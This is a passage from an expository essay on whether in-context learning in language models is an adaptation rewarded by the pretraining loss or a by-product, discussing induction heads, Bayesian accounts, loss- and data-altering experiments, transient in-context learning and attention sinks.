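| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

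On TriviaQA, GPT-3 could answer most questions without examples, so the examples added little. On the stray-symbol task, where a word might look like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", it could do almost nothing without them. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seemed to learn such tasks from the prompt because the tasks are too artificial to be common in web text, though the researchers could not confirm this. Examples did not always help, and no model learned to reverse words. But larger models often gained more from examples, as the hypothesis predicted.

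"Not anticipated" is therefore wrong as a general description, although nobody had forecast how well GPT-3 would do on each task. Whether people expected or intended an ability doesn't settle whether it is an adaptation, but the reason Radford and colleagues gave for their expectations is relevant because it concerns the training loss.

### The loss at each position

For documents of T tokens, we can write the pretraining loss as an average over positions:

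L = (1/T) Σ Lₜ, where Lₜ = average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs from t = 1 to T with equal weight on every position, and the average in Lₜ is over documents. At position 500 the model has 499 earlier tokens, and any use of them that makes the right token more probable lowers L₅₀₀, and therefore L, without an extra term for in-context learning.

Suppose half of all documents are the letter A repeated ten times and the other half are the letter B repeated ten times. A model that ignores earlier text gives each letter a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69 nats at every position (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that uses earlier text has a loss of 0.69 nats on the first letter and zero on the rest, so its average loss is 0.069 nats. In general, the most that using earlier tokens can reduce the average loss at position t is the mutual information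 between xₜ and those tokens, which is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise.

In this wide sense, in-context learning is hardly separate from the pretraining task. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, remark that sequence models are designed to use earlier elements of a sequence to predict later ones. But a model can do this in many ways, of which copying is the best understood, and the loss may reward only some of them.

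### How an induction head copies

GPT-2, GPT-3 and the models that Olsson and colleagues studied are all transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and copies information mainly from the positions whose keys match best.

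Olsson and colleagues illustrate induction heads with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" occurs several times. Their models split the phrase into four tokens, "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". On a later occurrence, the model has just read "urs" and has to predict what follows. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. **Mark the previous token.** A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of the first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" preceded it.
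2. **Match.** The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "urs", with these records and finds the position marked as following "urs".
3. **Copy.** The induction head reads which token stands at that position, "leys", and makes the model more likely to predict it.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which stored knowledge of language could not help to predict.

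An independent check also supported the description. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in a comment published with the paper that his group had replaced the attention of both heads in a small model with simplified versions. Restricting the first head's attention to the previous token preserved 99% of that head's contribution to lowering the loss. Restricting the induction head's attention to exact matches and the first token of the text preserved about 65% of its contribution. Allowing matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

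A one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the matching head uses information that an earlier layer has recorded. GPT-2 seems to have a second mechanism, in which the earlier head attends to the previous "urs" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. Gradient descent can produce either mechanism because the loss depends only on the model's output probabilities.

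Successfully copying a repeated token greatly reduces the loss on that token. Suppose the rest of the network gives the token a probability of 0.01, which is a loss of 4.61 nats. If an induction head raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51 nats, a reduction of about 4.1. If 5% of all tokens are repeats of this kind, the average loss falls by about 0.2 nats.

An induction head can also make predictions worse. In the *Harry Potter* passage, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" first appears. Models that had acquired induction heads predicted "Potter" worse than before, because they gave too much probability to another "Dursley". In the earlier example, raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.6 leaves 0.4 for all the others, which previously shared 0.99. If one of the others comes next, the loss rises by ln(0.99/0.4), or 0.91 nats. Copying therefore lowers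 the average loss if the repeat happens in more than about 18% of the cases where the head acts. If it happens in 60% of them, the false alarms add 0.03 nats to the average loss, and the net saving is still about 0.17 nats.

These figures are invented, but they show why frequency matters. An ability that saved 4.1 nats on one token in a million would lower the average loss by only about 0.000004 nats. Copying noticeably affects the loss curve, but Olsson and colleagues point out that many abilities that interest people, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it.

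### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points during training. The small ones had one to six layers. Some of these had only attention heads, and others also had MLPs, which process each position separately. The largest model had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They calculated each model's in-context learning score, which is how much lower its loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

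Within the first 5 billion tokens of training, the score rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer models never formed them, and their scores rose little.

Training reduces the loss rather than this score, though, and a model could raise the score by getting worse at token 50. In the small attention-only models, removing most of the heads that were not induction heads did raise the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that copying then supplied predictions that the missing heads used to make. The loss curve is better evidence that the change helped. The loss fell visibly faster during this period, and the curves of deeper small models separated from the one-layer model's. Most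 of the differences that Olsson and colleagues found on individual tokens in the *Harry Potter* passage involved repeated text.

Induction heads and higher scores appeared together, but this is only a correlation, and a third development could have produced both. For example, the models may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow both induction heads and other mechanisms for using context. The largest models were saved at only 14 or 15 points during training, so the timing is less precise for them.

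In one of two more direct tests, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix information from a position and the position before it. This change builds in the first step of the copying procedure, so a single layer can do the rest. One-layer models with the change showed the sudden rise in the score, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. These results support a causal link between copying and the rise, but easier access to the previous token might help with more than copying.

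In the other experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from trained small models. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, which they call strong causal evidence. In small models with MLPs, they consider the evidence strong that induction heads contribute to the score, but only moderate that they account for most of it, because removing a head can also disturb the MLPs that depend on it. They did not remove heads from the large models, so for those models the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rested on correlation and on the resemblance to small models.

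Later work partly fills this gap with causal evidence from larger language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights had to predict artificial token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse but still better than chance. Removing equal numbers of other heads made little difference. However, the artificial task may depend on induction heads more than predicting ordinary text does.

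In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed mathematically how gradient descent builds these heads in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task that requires learning from context. They proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that 3 of these account for the appearance of the induction head. The time it takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. Because the task rewards in-context learning by design, the analysis explains how training can produce an induction head when copying lowers the loss, but doesn't measure how much copying lowers the loss on ordinary text.

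This is good evidence that copying repeated text lowers the pretraining loss, but not yet that induction heads formed during training because copying lowers the loss.

### From copying to new tasks

Learning a new label mapping from a few examples is a much broader ability than copying. The earlier prompt labels two complaints about restaurants "blue" and one compliment "red", and then gives a new compliment. At the final colon, an induction head that uses only exact matches can match the three earlier colons, which are followed by "blue", "red" and "blue". If it attends to these three labels equally, it gives "blue" twice as much weight as "red", although the correct label is "red". To get the right answer, the model has to use the new review's similarity to the earlier compliment.

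Some induction heads seem able to match by resemblance. Olsson and colleagues wrote lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and numbered the four combinations from 0 to 3, so that "June lion" got a 0 and "blue pear" a 3. When the number was due, one head in their model with 13 billion weights directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same combination, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had attended to all earlier lines equally. It often ignored lines that shared a word with the current one but had a different number. It also copied repeated random tokens, so it met the strict definition of an induction head. Another head that met this definition helped with translation by attending to the word in the earlier language whose translation was due next.

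A mechanism that copies text may also handle some new tasks if earlier layers represent the text in suitable terms, such as "month and animal". But Olsson and colleagues present the heads that do this as anecdotal examples, and a few heads that help with a few tasks don't show that induction heads are responsible for learning from examples in general.

The in-context learning score and few-shot performance may not measure the same ability. After the sudden change, the score was about 0.4 nats for both two-layer models and the model with 13 billion weights. Large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. By contrast, Brown and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from examples. Olsson and colleagues add that saving 0.4 nats may be harder for a model whose loss is already low, so larger models may have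 improved somewhat despite their equal scores. Still, a model can acquire most of its score early in training and remain poor at tasks like unscrambling words.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had already learned, and they thought the answer might differ between tasks. No one could learn French from a few dozen sentence pairs, so the pairs must lead the model to use what it already knows. The model seems more likely to learn something new from examples of scrambled words.

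### Inference about a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an influential theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Real documents are coherent over long stretches, and in the theory a hidden "concept", such as the topic or format, influences the whole document. Inferring the concept therefore helps a model predict what comes next. When the examples in a prompt share a concept, the model infers it from them in the same way and applies it to the new case.

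If k stands for the possible concepts or tasks, the ideal prediction is:

p(next token | text) = Σₖ p(next token | text, task k) × p(task k | text)

Suppose a model has learned two kinds of list, countries with their capitals and countries with their currencies, and assigns them equal probability. It gives the correct capital a probability of 0.9 in a list of capitals and 0.01 in a list of currencies. Before any examples, it gives "Tokyo" after "Japan:" a probability of about 0.46. If "France: Paris" comes first, the odds that this is a list of capitals become 90 to 1, and the probability of "Tokyo" rises to about 0.89. The loss on that token falls from 0.79 to 0.12 nats. The calculation is the same whether the list comes from a training document or a user's prompt.

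Not knowing the task in advance adds little to the loss. If there are N equally likely tasks, an ideal predictor gives any document at least 1/N of the probability that a predictor that knew the task would give it. The uncertainty therefore adds at most log N to the total loss on the document, or log(N)/τ per token in a document of τ tokens. The added loss equals this limit for the documents made of only As or only Bs, where N = 2 and τ = 10. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a theoretical limit of the same form for a certain class of transformers.

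If Xie and colleagues are right, pretraining rewards recognising which familiar task a document involves, as well as copying. A model that can do this will predict coherent documents better, even where no phrase repeats. The theory also does not depend on induction heads. Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset to test the theory, and both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned in context. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, keeps a running summary, and needs no attention heads.

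However, they also found that larger models learned better in context on the artificial data than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of few-shot ability. The loss may still have rewarded in-context learning, since two models can reach the same average in different ways, one through better use of context and the other through better stored knowledge.

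Researchers dispute whether language models perform Bayesian inference. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after the next example. If she gives "red" 60%, and would move to 70% on seeing "red" and 45% on seeing "blue", she satisfies this rule, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year which found that language models violate the rule and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. It also cites other work that describes in-context learning as consistent with Bayesian learning. Xie and colleagues' own models were sensitive to the order of examples. Imperfect inference can still lower the training loss, because predictions don't have to be perfect to reduce it, only better than before.

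Dai and colleagues described the computation differently in 2022, proposing that language models implicitly perform gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent can give the same answer as the Bayesian inference that Xie and colleagues proposed. Suppose a learner has to estimate w in y = wx and sees one example, x = 1 and y = 1. A gradient step from w = 0 on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.5, gives w = 0.5. A Bayesian who starts with an estimate of 0 and is as uncertain about w as about the noise in y also arrives at 0.5. Experiments that measure only a model's answers might not distinguish these procedures, and the loss would be the same for both, because it depends only on the answers.

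For the same reason, the loss may not determine which of two ways of handling labels a network learns. Suppose every collection of labelled reviews in the training data uses either "positive" and "negative" or "1" and "0". One network considers only these two schemes, so its uncertainty adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to its loss on each document. A second network treats 1,000 schemes as equally likely, including "red" and "blue", and its uncertainty may add up to 6.9 nats. The first network has the lower loss on this training data, although only the second could follow the restaurant prompt. If documents keep introducing new labels, the first network gives the right labels very little probability, and the second has the lower loss.

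Ordinary text contains some material of each kind. Many lists follow familiar patterns, while readers of glossaries, tables with their own codes and computer programs with new variable names have to learn something new as they read. Brown and colleagues pointed out that tasks can recur within a single document, but they did not intend their illustration of such documents to represent the training data. The reward for learning unfamiliar mappings during pretraining depends on how common documents with such mappings are, and on how much learning them lowers the loss beyond what copying and recognizing familiar tasks already achieve.

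The ability to follow the restaurant prompt could also arise without being rewarded, if the easiest mechanism for copying phrases and recognising familiar tasks happened to work for new mappings too. In Sober's terms, there would then be selection for copying and for recognising tasks, but only selection of the ability to learn new mappings. The evidence so far supports the view that the loss rewards copying repeated text, and Xie and colleagues give good reason to think that it rewards recognising familiar tasks. The evidence doesn't settle whether the loss rewarded learning an arbitrary new mapping from a few examples, so whether "in-context learning" was rewarded depends on which of these abilities the phrase describes.

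## Experiments that remove the benefit of in-context learning

Researchers can test whether training kept a capability because it lowered the loss by removing that benefit and training again. If the benefit explains the capability, the capability should weaken or never appear. If the capability is a by-product of another trait, it should survive as long as that trait does.

If the ability to learn new label mappings is a by-product of copying, it should decline when copying no longer lowers the loss, and persist when copying still lowers the loss but learning new mappings does not. If training produced the ability because it lowers the loss itself, the two experiments should give the opposite results.

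An ability can also outlast its benefit. If someone replaced the one-weight network's loss with a constant after training, the slope would be zero and w would stay where it was. A trained network may likewise keep an ability only because it was useful earlier in training, so the most informative experiments start from random weights.

### Reward and opportunity

The simplest way to remove the benefit is to change the training text so that earlier tokens no longer help predict later ones. But this also removes the data a network could learn the ability from. Kittens raised in darkness see poorly afterwards, which shows that their visual systems need light to develop, but not that natural selection favoured sight. Similarly, a network trained on text without repeated phrases may fail to copy them, whether copying is an adaptation or a by-product.

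Changing the loss avoids part of this problem. Each token in a training text is both a prediction target and context for predicting later tokens. Deleting a repeated phrase removes it from both roles. If researchers instead keep the phrase in the text but exclude it from the loss, the network can still use it to predict later tokens, but predicting the phrase itself correctly no longer lowers the loss.

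Either method can make an ability harmful instead of just removing its benefit. If the ability then disappears, its effect on the loss clearly mattered, but we don't learn whether the ability would have survived with no effect.

### Clustered and skewed data

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) changed the training data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. A training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. In the basic version, a character kept the same label throughout training.

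The researchers varied the share of "bursty" sequences, in which the final character had already appeared three times with its label. In these, the network could get the label from either the context or its weights. In the other sequences, the eight preceding characters were drawn at random from about 1,600, so they included the final character only about once in 200 sequences.

To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the network two characters it had never seen, four times each, and randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1. Networks trained on more bursty sequences did better on this test and worse at recalling stored labels. In-context learning was therefore weaker in networks whose training data made it less useful, but those data also contained fewer examples from which to learn matching.

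Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the benefit of in-context learning from the opportunity for it. Chan and colleagues kept 90% of the sequences bursty and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, then to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored copies. The context contained the answer equally often in each case. With only 100 characters, each one appears often enough for the network to store its label in its weights, and using the context then adds little. As the number of characters rose, in-context learning improved and recall from the weights declined. The results were similar when the researchers tested the networks on their training characters with new labels, which suggests that the weaker in-context learning with 100 characters was not simply a failure to match unfamiliar ones.

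They also gave each character several possible labels and picked one at random for each sequence. This made stored labels less useful, and in-context learning improved again.

In most of these experiments, networks that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other. Both kinds coexisted when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made a character's frequency proportional to 1/rank^α, so at α = 1 the most common character appears twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. With this setting, which roughly fits word frequencies in natural languages, the network stored the labels of common characters and could still learn new labels from context. At α = 3, three characters made up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared.

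However, a benefit alone did not produce in-context learning. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on the in-context test, although they had as many weights as the transformer and the same training data. Xie and colleagues' LSTMs did learn in context, so this failure may depend on the task.

These results favour the view that a simple form of learning from examples is an adaptation. In this form, the network finds a similar character and uses its label. The results don't distinguish learning a new mapping from copying, because every correct answer required the network to copy a label from the context.

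*Contrast Matters* (2026) describes a related effect in fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model. When the examples in the context resembled the target, models became more prone to copy labels blindly and relied less on their weights than when the examples contrasted with it. So later training can also shift the balance between these abilities toward whichever one the data rewards.

### Noise in place of parallel phrases

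Ordinary web pages contain few lists of labelled examples but many pairs of phrases built on the same pattern. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, give the example of a medical text that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one step on earlier phrases in a passage and measured how much this improved its prediction of a later token. A large improvement suggested that the phrases followed a common pattern.

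They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes, from 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. For comparison, they trained other copies on text with the same amount of noise in random places. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a few words, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

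Training on text with noise in the parallel phrases reduced accuracy, measured as the margin above chance, by an average of 51.1% relative to training on clean text. Random noise reduced it by 1.5%. The models trained with noisy parallel phrases could still learn the tasks through fine-tuning on 128 examples, so the noise had mainly damaged their ability to learn from a prompt. After fine-tuning, the smallest of these models scored 49.9%, compared with 50.4% for the version trained with random noise, and the largest scored 62.4%, compared with 62.1%.

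Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment but spared pairs of phrases that ended in the same two tokens, to keep simple repetitions intact. Accuracy still fell by 37.9%. On the task of copying words it fell by 81.8%, even though copying repeated phrases still helped the model predict the training text. This task also requires the model to recognise from the examples that it should copy. If the broad ability were only a by-product of copying repeated text, it should have declined much less.

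But the noise made learning from context harmful. In the earlier list of countries and capitals, including "France: Paris" lowered the combined probability of every token other than "Tokyo" after "Japan:" from 0.54 to 0.11. If a random token replaces "Tokyo", using the context typically raises the model's loss by about 1.6 nats. Chen and colleagues chose noise because they started from trained models and wanted the models to unlearn what they had acquired.

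The experiment therefore favours the view that the broad ability is an adaptation, in the sense that whether it persists depends on its effect on the loss. It is weaker evidence about why the ability first appeared. It doesn't distinguish learning an unfamiliar mapping from recognising a familiar task, since both can help a model predict parallel phrases. It favours neither view of copying repeated text, because the tests measured copying only as a task that the model had to infer from examples.

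### Taking copyable tokens out of the loss

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (first circulated as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*), changed the loss rather than the text. They trained two models with a billion weights each from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted by exact copying. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, the first "leys" after "urs" would count towards the loss, but later ones would not.

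Copying could have correctly predicted the 31.7% of tokens that the rule excluded, although many of them, such as "the" after "of", are easy to predict without copying.

The researchers tested copying with repeated sequences of 25 random tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the standard model continued the sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, and the model with the changed loss did so 13.3% of the time. A control model, for which they excluded the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so having less training signal did not explain the difference. When training ended at 19,900 steps, the changed model's accuracy was still 66% below the standard model's. Only 1 of the changed model's 128 attention heads ever showed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the standard model.

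This experiment penalised copying as well as removing the reward for it. A token counted towards the loss only if it had never followed the preceding token earlier in the passage, so an exact copy was always wrong for the tokens that counted. The model trained this way seems to have learned to avoid copying. Of the ten heads that best matched earlier tokens, six made the token to be copied less likely, compared with two in the standard model.

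After 5,000 steps, the standard model had a loss of 2.67 nats on ordinary text, the control model 2.70, and the changed model 3.76. The 1.09-nat difference between the standard and changed models probably overstates how much copying reduces loss, because the changed model had learned to avoid copying.

For copying repeated text, these results strongly favour adaptation, but some of the remaining third of the ability could be a by-product of heads that are useful for other reasons. Heads that record the previous token also help assemble words from their pieces, so training may favour them even when copying isn't rewarded. When Şahin and colleagues fed the output of a trained layer containing such heads into the later layers of an untrained network, some heads in those later layers matched earlier tokens slightly more. The highest matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122 on a scale from 0 to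 1.

The broader ability gave a more complicated result. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks with five examples in the prompt, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts whose examples never contained the correct answer. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Standard model, ordinary prompt | Changed loss, ordinary prompt | Standard model, answer absent | Changed loss, answer absent |
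|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |
| Topic of a news story | 32.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Average of all 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Şahin and colleagues conclude that models can learn to give answers that are absent from the prompt even when training suppresses copying. The first three rows support this well. A model can't copy the past tense of a new verb from examples about other verbs, yet the model with the changed loss did better than the standard one. The ability survived without the reward for copying, so it isn't a by-product of copying. We should expect this if the loss also rewards recognising familiar tasks.

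The sentiment test is closer to the restaurant prompt, where the answer "red" has already appeared as a label. With ordinary prompts, the changed model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 17.4%. This drop fits the view that learning a label mapping depends on copying and declines with it. But the changed model may have worked out the right label and avoided it because it had just appeared after the same cue.

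The habit of avoiding repetition also makes this task's results hard to interpret when the correct answer is absent from the examples. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", all five examples have the wrong label, and a model that avoids repetition will tend to choose the right one without having understood the text. The experiment therefore doesn't help decide whether the ability to learn a new label mapping is an adaptation or a by-product.

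A stricter version also excluded tokens that were similar to a copyable one, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% with ordinary prompts and 12.8% with the answer absent. The model still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, but it was much worse at plurals. Because this rule removed so much of the training signal, the decline may not be due to the loss of copying alone.

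Şahin and colleagues also recalculated Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The score jumped early in training in the standard model but not in the model with the changed loss. When they used only tokens that copying could not predict, neither model showed a jump, and their scores were similar. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore good evidence about copying but not about the broader ability.

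### Suppressing a mechanism

Before changing the loss, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads while still rewarding copying. They penalized the attention pattern typical of these heads, but the network learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they repeatedly reset these heads to random values in a model with 160 million weights, training produced about three times as many induction heads as usual.

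Training restored copying even where the model had to use a different attention pattern, just as it restored the disturbed weight in the one-weight network. These results are more direct evidence that copying is an adaptation than its presence in a finished model is. Şahin and colleagues also cite Wang and Murfet (2026), who sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million weights by changing how much particular tokens counted in training.

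Suppressing a trait can also reveal whether it has to form before another. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies this in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Some of their attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These links appear suddenly, and the models' grammatical abilities improve immediately afterwards. According to Şahin and colleagues, the study shows that the links are necessary for those abilities.

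A trait can depend on another trait, as flight depends on feathers, without being a by-product of it. In the masked language models, the loss continued to fall steeply after the grammatical links had levelled off, so the later abilities may have helped to reduce it. This is only weak evidence that those abilities are adaptations, and it does not support either view of in-context learning, which the study did not test.

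The sudden growth of induction heads could have been a similar prerequisite for learning tasks from examples. Şahin and colleagues' experiment counts against this. The model with the changed loss never had the sudden growth, but it began to solve tasks whose answers don't appear in the context at about the same time as the standard model. It also developed function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that these heads matter more for learning from examples than induction heads do, although many of them start out as induction heads.

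### In-context learning that fades

A capability can also lose its benefit without any change to the data or the loss, if the network learns a better way to make the same predictions. Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same kind of characters for up to 50 million steps. All their training sequences were bursty, so the network could have read every answer from the context.

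In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while recall from the weights slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout. The same happened in networks of different depths and when Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with the numerical representations that LLaMA language models use for tokens.

Training can discard an ability that was sufficient for the task because the loss can still fall after a network gets every answer right, for instance if the probability of the right answers rises from 0.99 to 0.999. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never perfectly matches two drawings of the same character, so stored labels can eventually give the right answers higher probabilities. Once the stored labels are good enough, reading the context contributes little.

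They also found signs that in-context learning competes with storing labels in the weights. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks, which have more room for both strategies. Width did not consistently help networks whose data required in-context learning, so the slower fading probably came from reduced competition. Moderate weight decay prevented the fading for the full length of training, perhaps because learning from context requires smaller weights than storing labels does. An ability that no longer improves predictions may then still help keep the total objective low, because the objective also penalizes large weights.

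In-context learning declined as the network got better at storing labels. A by-product of storing labels should have grown instead, so the decline counts against that explanation. The decline fits an adaptation that lost its advantage, but a by-product of some other early trait would also decline if training discarded that trait. The result is therefore only weak evidence that in-context learning was an adaptation for learning label mappings, and it is not evidence about copying repeated text.

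Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the rival strategies in a simpler transformer with two layers of attention heads. Each sequence contained two labelled characters and a third to label. In training, for example, character X might always have the label 24 and Y the label 25. When the researchers swapped these labels in the context, the network earlier in training followed the swap and gave X the label 25. By the end of training, it ignored the swap and gave X the label 24.

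With its final strategy, the network still did well only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the sequence, but it no longer mattered which character the label accompanied. When the correct label was next to the wrong character, the network chose it 98.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. The network was combining a stored association with a label copied from the context.

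The two strategies used largely the same heads in the second layer. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own in this network and depended on the slow development of the strategy that later replaced it. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The benefit of in-context learning therefore only partly explains why it emerged, because some of the components it needed also served the other strategy.

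When the researchers used the same drawing in the context and as the character to label, in-context learning persisted. The network could now match the two exactly, although stored labels were still available. Making in-context learning more effective made it last, which favours the view that this simple kind of label learning is an adaptation. The result also suggests that gradient training can produce the kind of competition between mechanisms that Garson's theory requires, although the mechanisms here shared many of their parts. Both strategies used copying, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would have kept copying if it had stopped being useful.

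### From small networks to large models

The networks that learned characters had one narrow task, and only the final label counted towards their loss, whereas a language model has to predict almost every token in texts that keep introducing new names. Singh, Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning faded more slowly when there were more characters, and peaked later when the characters' frequencies were moderately unequal. They thought the large vocabulary and very unequal word frequencies of language might explain why nobody had yet documented fading in large language models. They didn't test any large language models, so their results show that gradient descent can discard in-context learning while the loss falls, but not that it does so in models like GPT-3.

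The evidence on copying is consistent across model sizes. The formation of induction heads depended on what training rewarded in both Wang and Murfet's model, which had 3 million weights, and Şahin and colleagues' main models, which had a billion. Şahin and colleagues report similar trends in a model with 2.8 billion weights. Two more runs of the smaller model from other random starting points also gave similar patterns.

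The case is weaker for learning from examples. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, noise in the parallel phrases reduced average accuracy by about 71% in the smallest model, 52% in the next, and 37% and 38% in the two largest. The effect was still substantial in the largest models, but it would be risky to assume these figures hold for much larger ones. GPT-3 has more than 60 times as many weights as the largest model in Şahin and colleagues' experiment, and Brown and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from examples. Large models may also work out a rule for tasks that small models solve by copying.

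*From Copying to Composition* (2026) addresses this last difficulty with prompts in which copying a similar example and applying the supplied mappings lead to different answers. Researchers could combine such prompts with a more selective change to the loss. They could exclude the tokens that a model can predict only by applying a mapping newly introduced in the text, such as a table's own codes, while still rewarding ordinary repetition and familiar tasks. If the model could still learn invented labels from a prompt, that would favour a by-product, whereas losing only that ability would favour an adaptation.

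## Capabilities that arise as by-products

A by-product of training, in the strict sense, is something the network could have lacked without predicting its training text any worse. *Emergence of scale-free syntax networks* (Corominas Murtra, Valverde and Solé, 2007) restates three criteria that Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde proposed in 2006 for recognising an evolutionary spandrel. A spandrel is a by-product of the rules for building a system, it has definite, non-random features, and its structure reveals some of those rules. The triangular spandrels of San Marco meet all three criteria. They result from setting a dome on arches, they always taper in the same way, and an architect who saw only the triangles could infer the arches.

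Corominas Murtra and colleagues applied the idea to children's speech. They drew a network for each of several recordings of one child, linking words that the child had connected grammatically. At about age two, the network quickly changed from sparse and tree-like to dense, and a few words, such as "a" and "the", had a great many links. They concluded that some key features of syntax might not be adaptive. They also treated "by-product" and "exaptation" as equivalent, although a by-product becomes an exaptation only when it has a use.

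The marks are not enough to identify a by-product. A bird's wing also has a definite structure that reveals how limbs develop, but wings are not by-products. The third mark does suggest an experiment, though. We can change a building rule and see whether the structure changes too. If it does, we still have to ask whether the structure lowered the loss.

### Attention sinks

One building rule of transformers concerns attention. An attention head gives a score to each position it can see, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

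weight on position j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of k)

The sum runs over all visible positions, so the weights always add up to one, even when no position is relevant to the head. If the head scores 100 positions equally, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds an average of the information from all of them to the model's calculations. If the first position scores 10 and the other 99 score 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.996. The head then adds almost nothing, as long as the information it copies from the first position is close to zero.

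Trained models often put attention weight on a position regardless of its content, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found strong sinks on the first token in about 78% of the 16,128 attention heads of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also reports sinks in image models and in models that fill in missing words. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the marker at the start of the text.

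Ran-Milo (2026) asked in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* whether sinks are by-products of training or something a model needs. He studied a task that resembles the work of the apostrophe head. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at one trigger token, and zero everywhere else. He proved that a single softmax attention layer can do this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger.

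If the layer put some weight on ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero, it would have to treat their content as zero to keep it out of the output. But at the trigger it has to output the average of that content, which it can't do if it has erased it. The start marker carries no content, so the layer can safely put its weight there.

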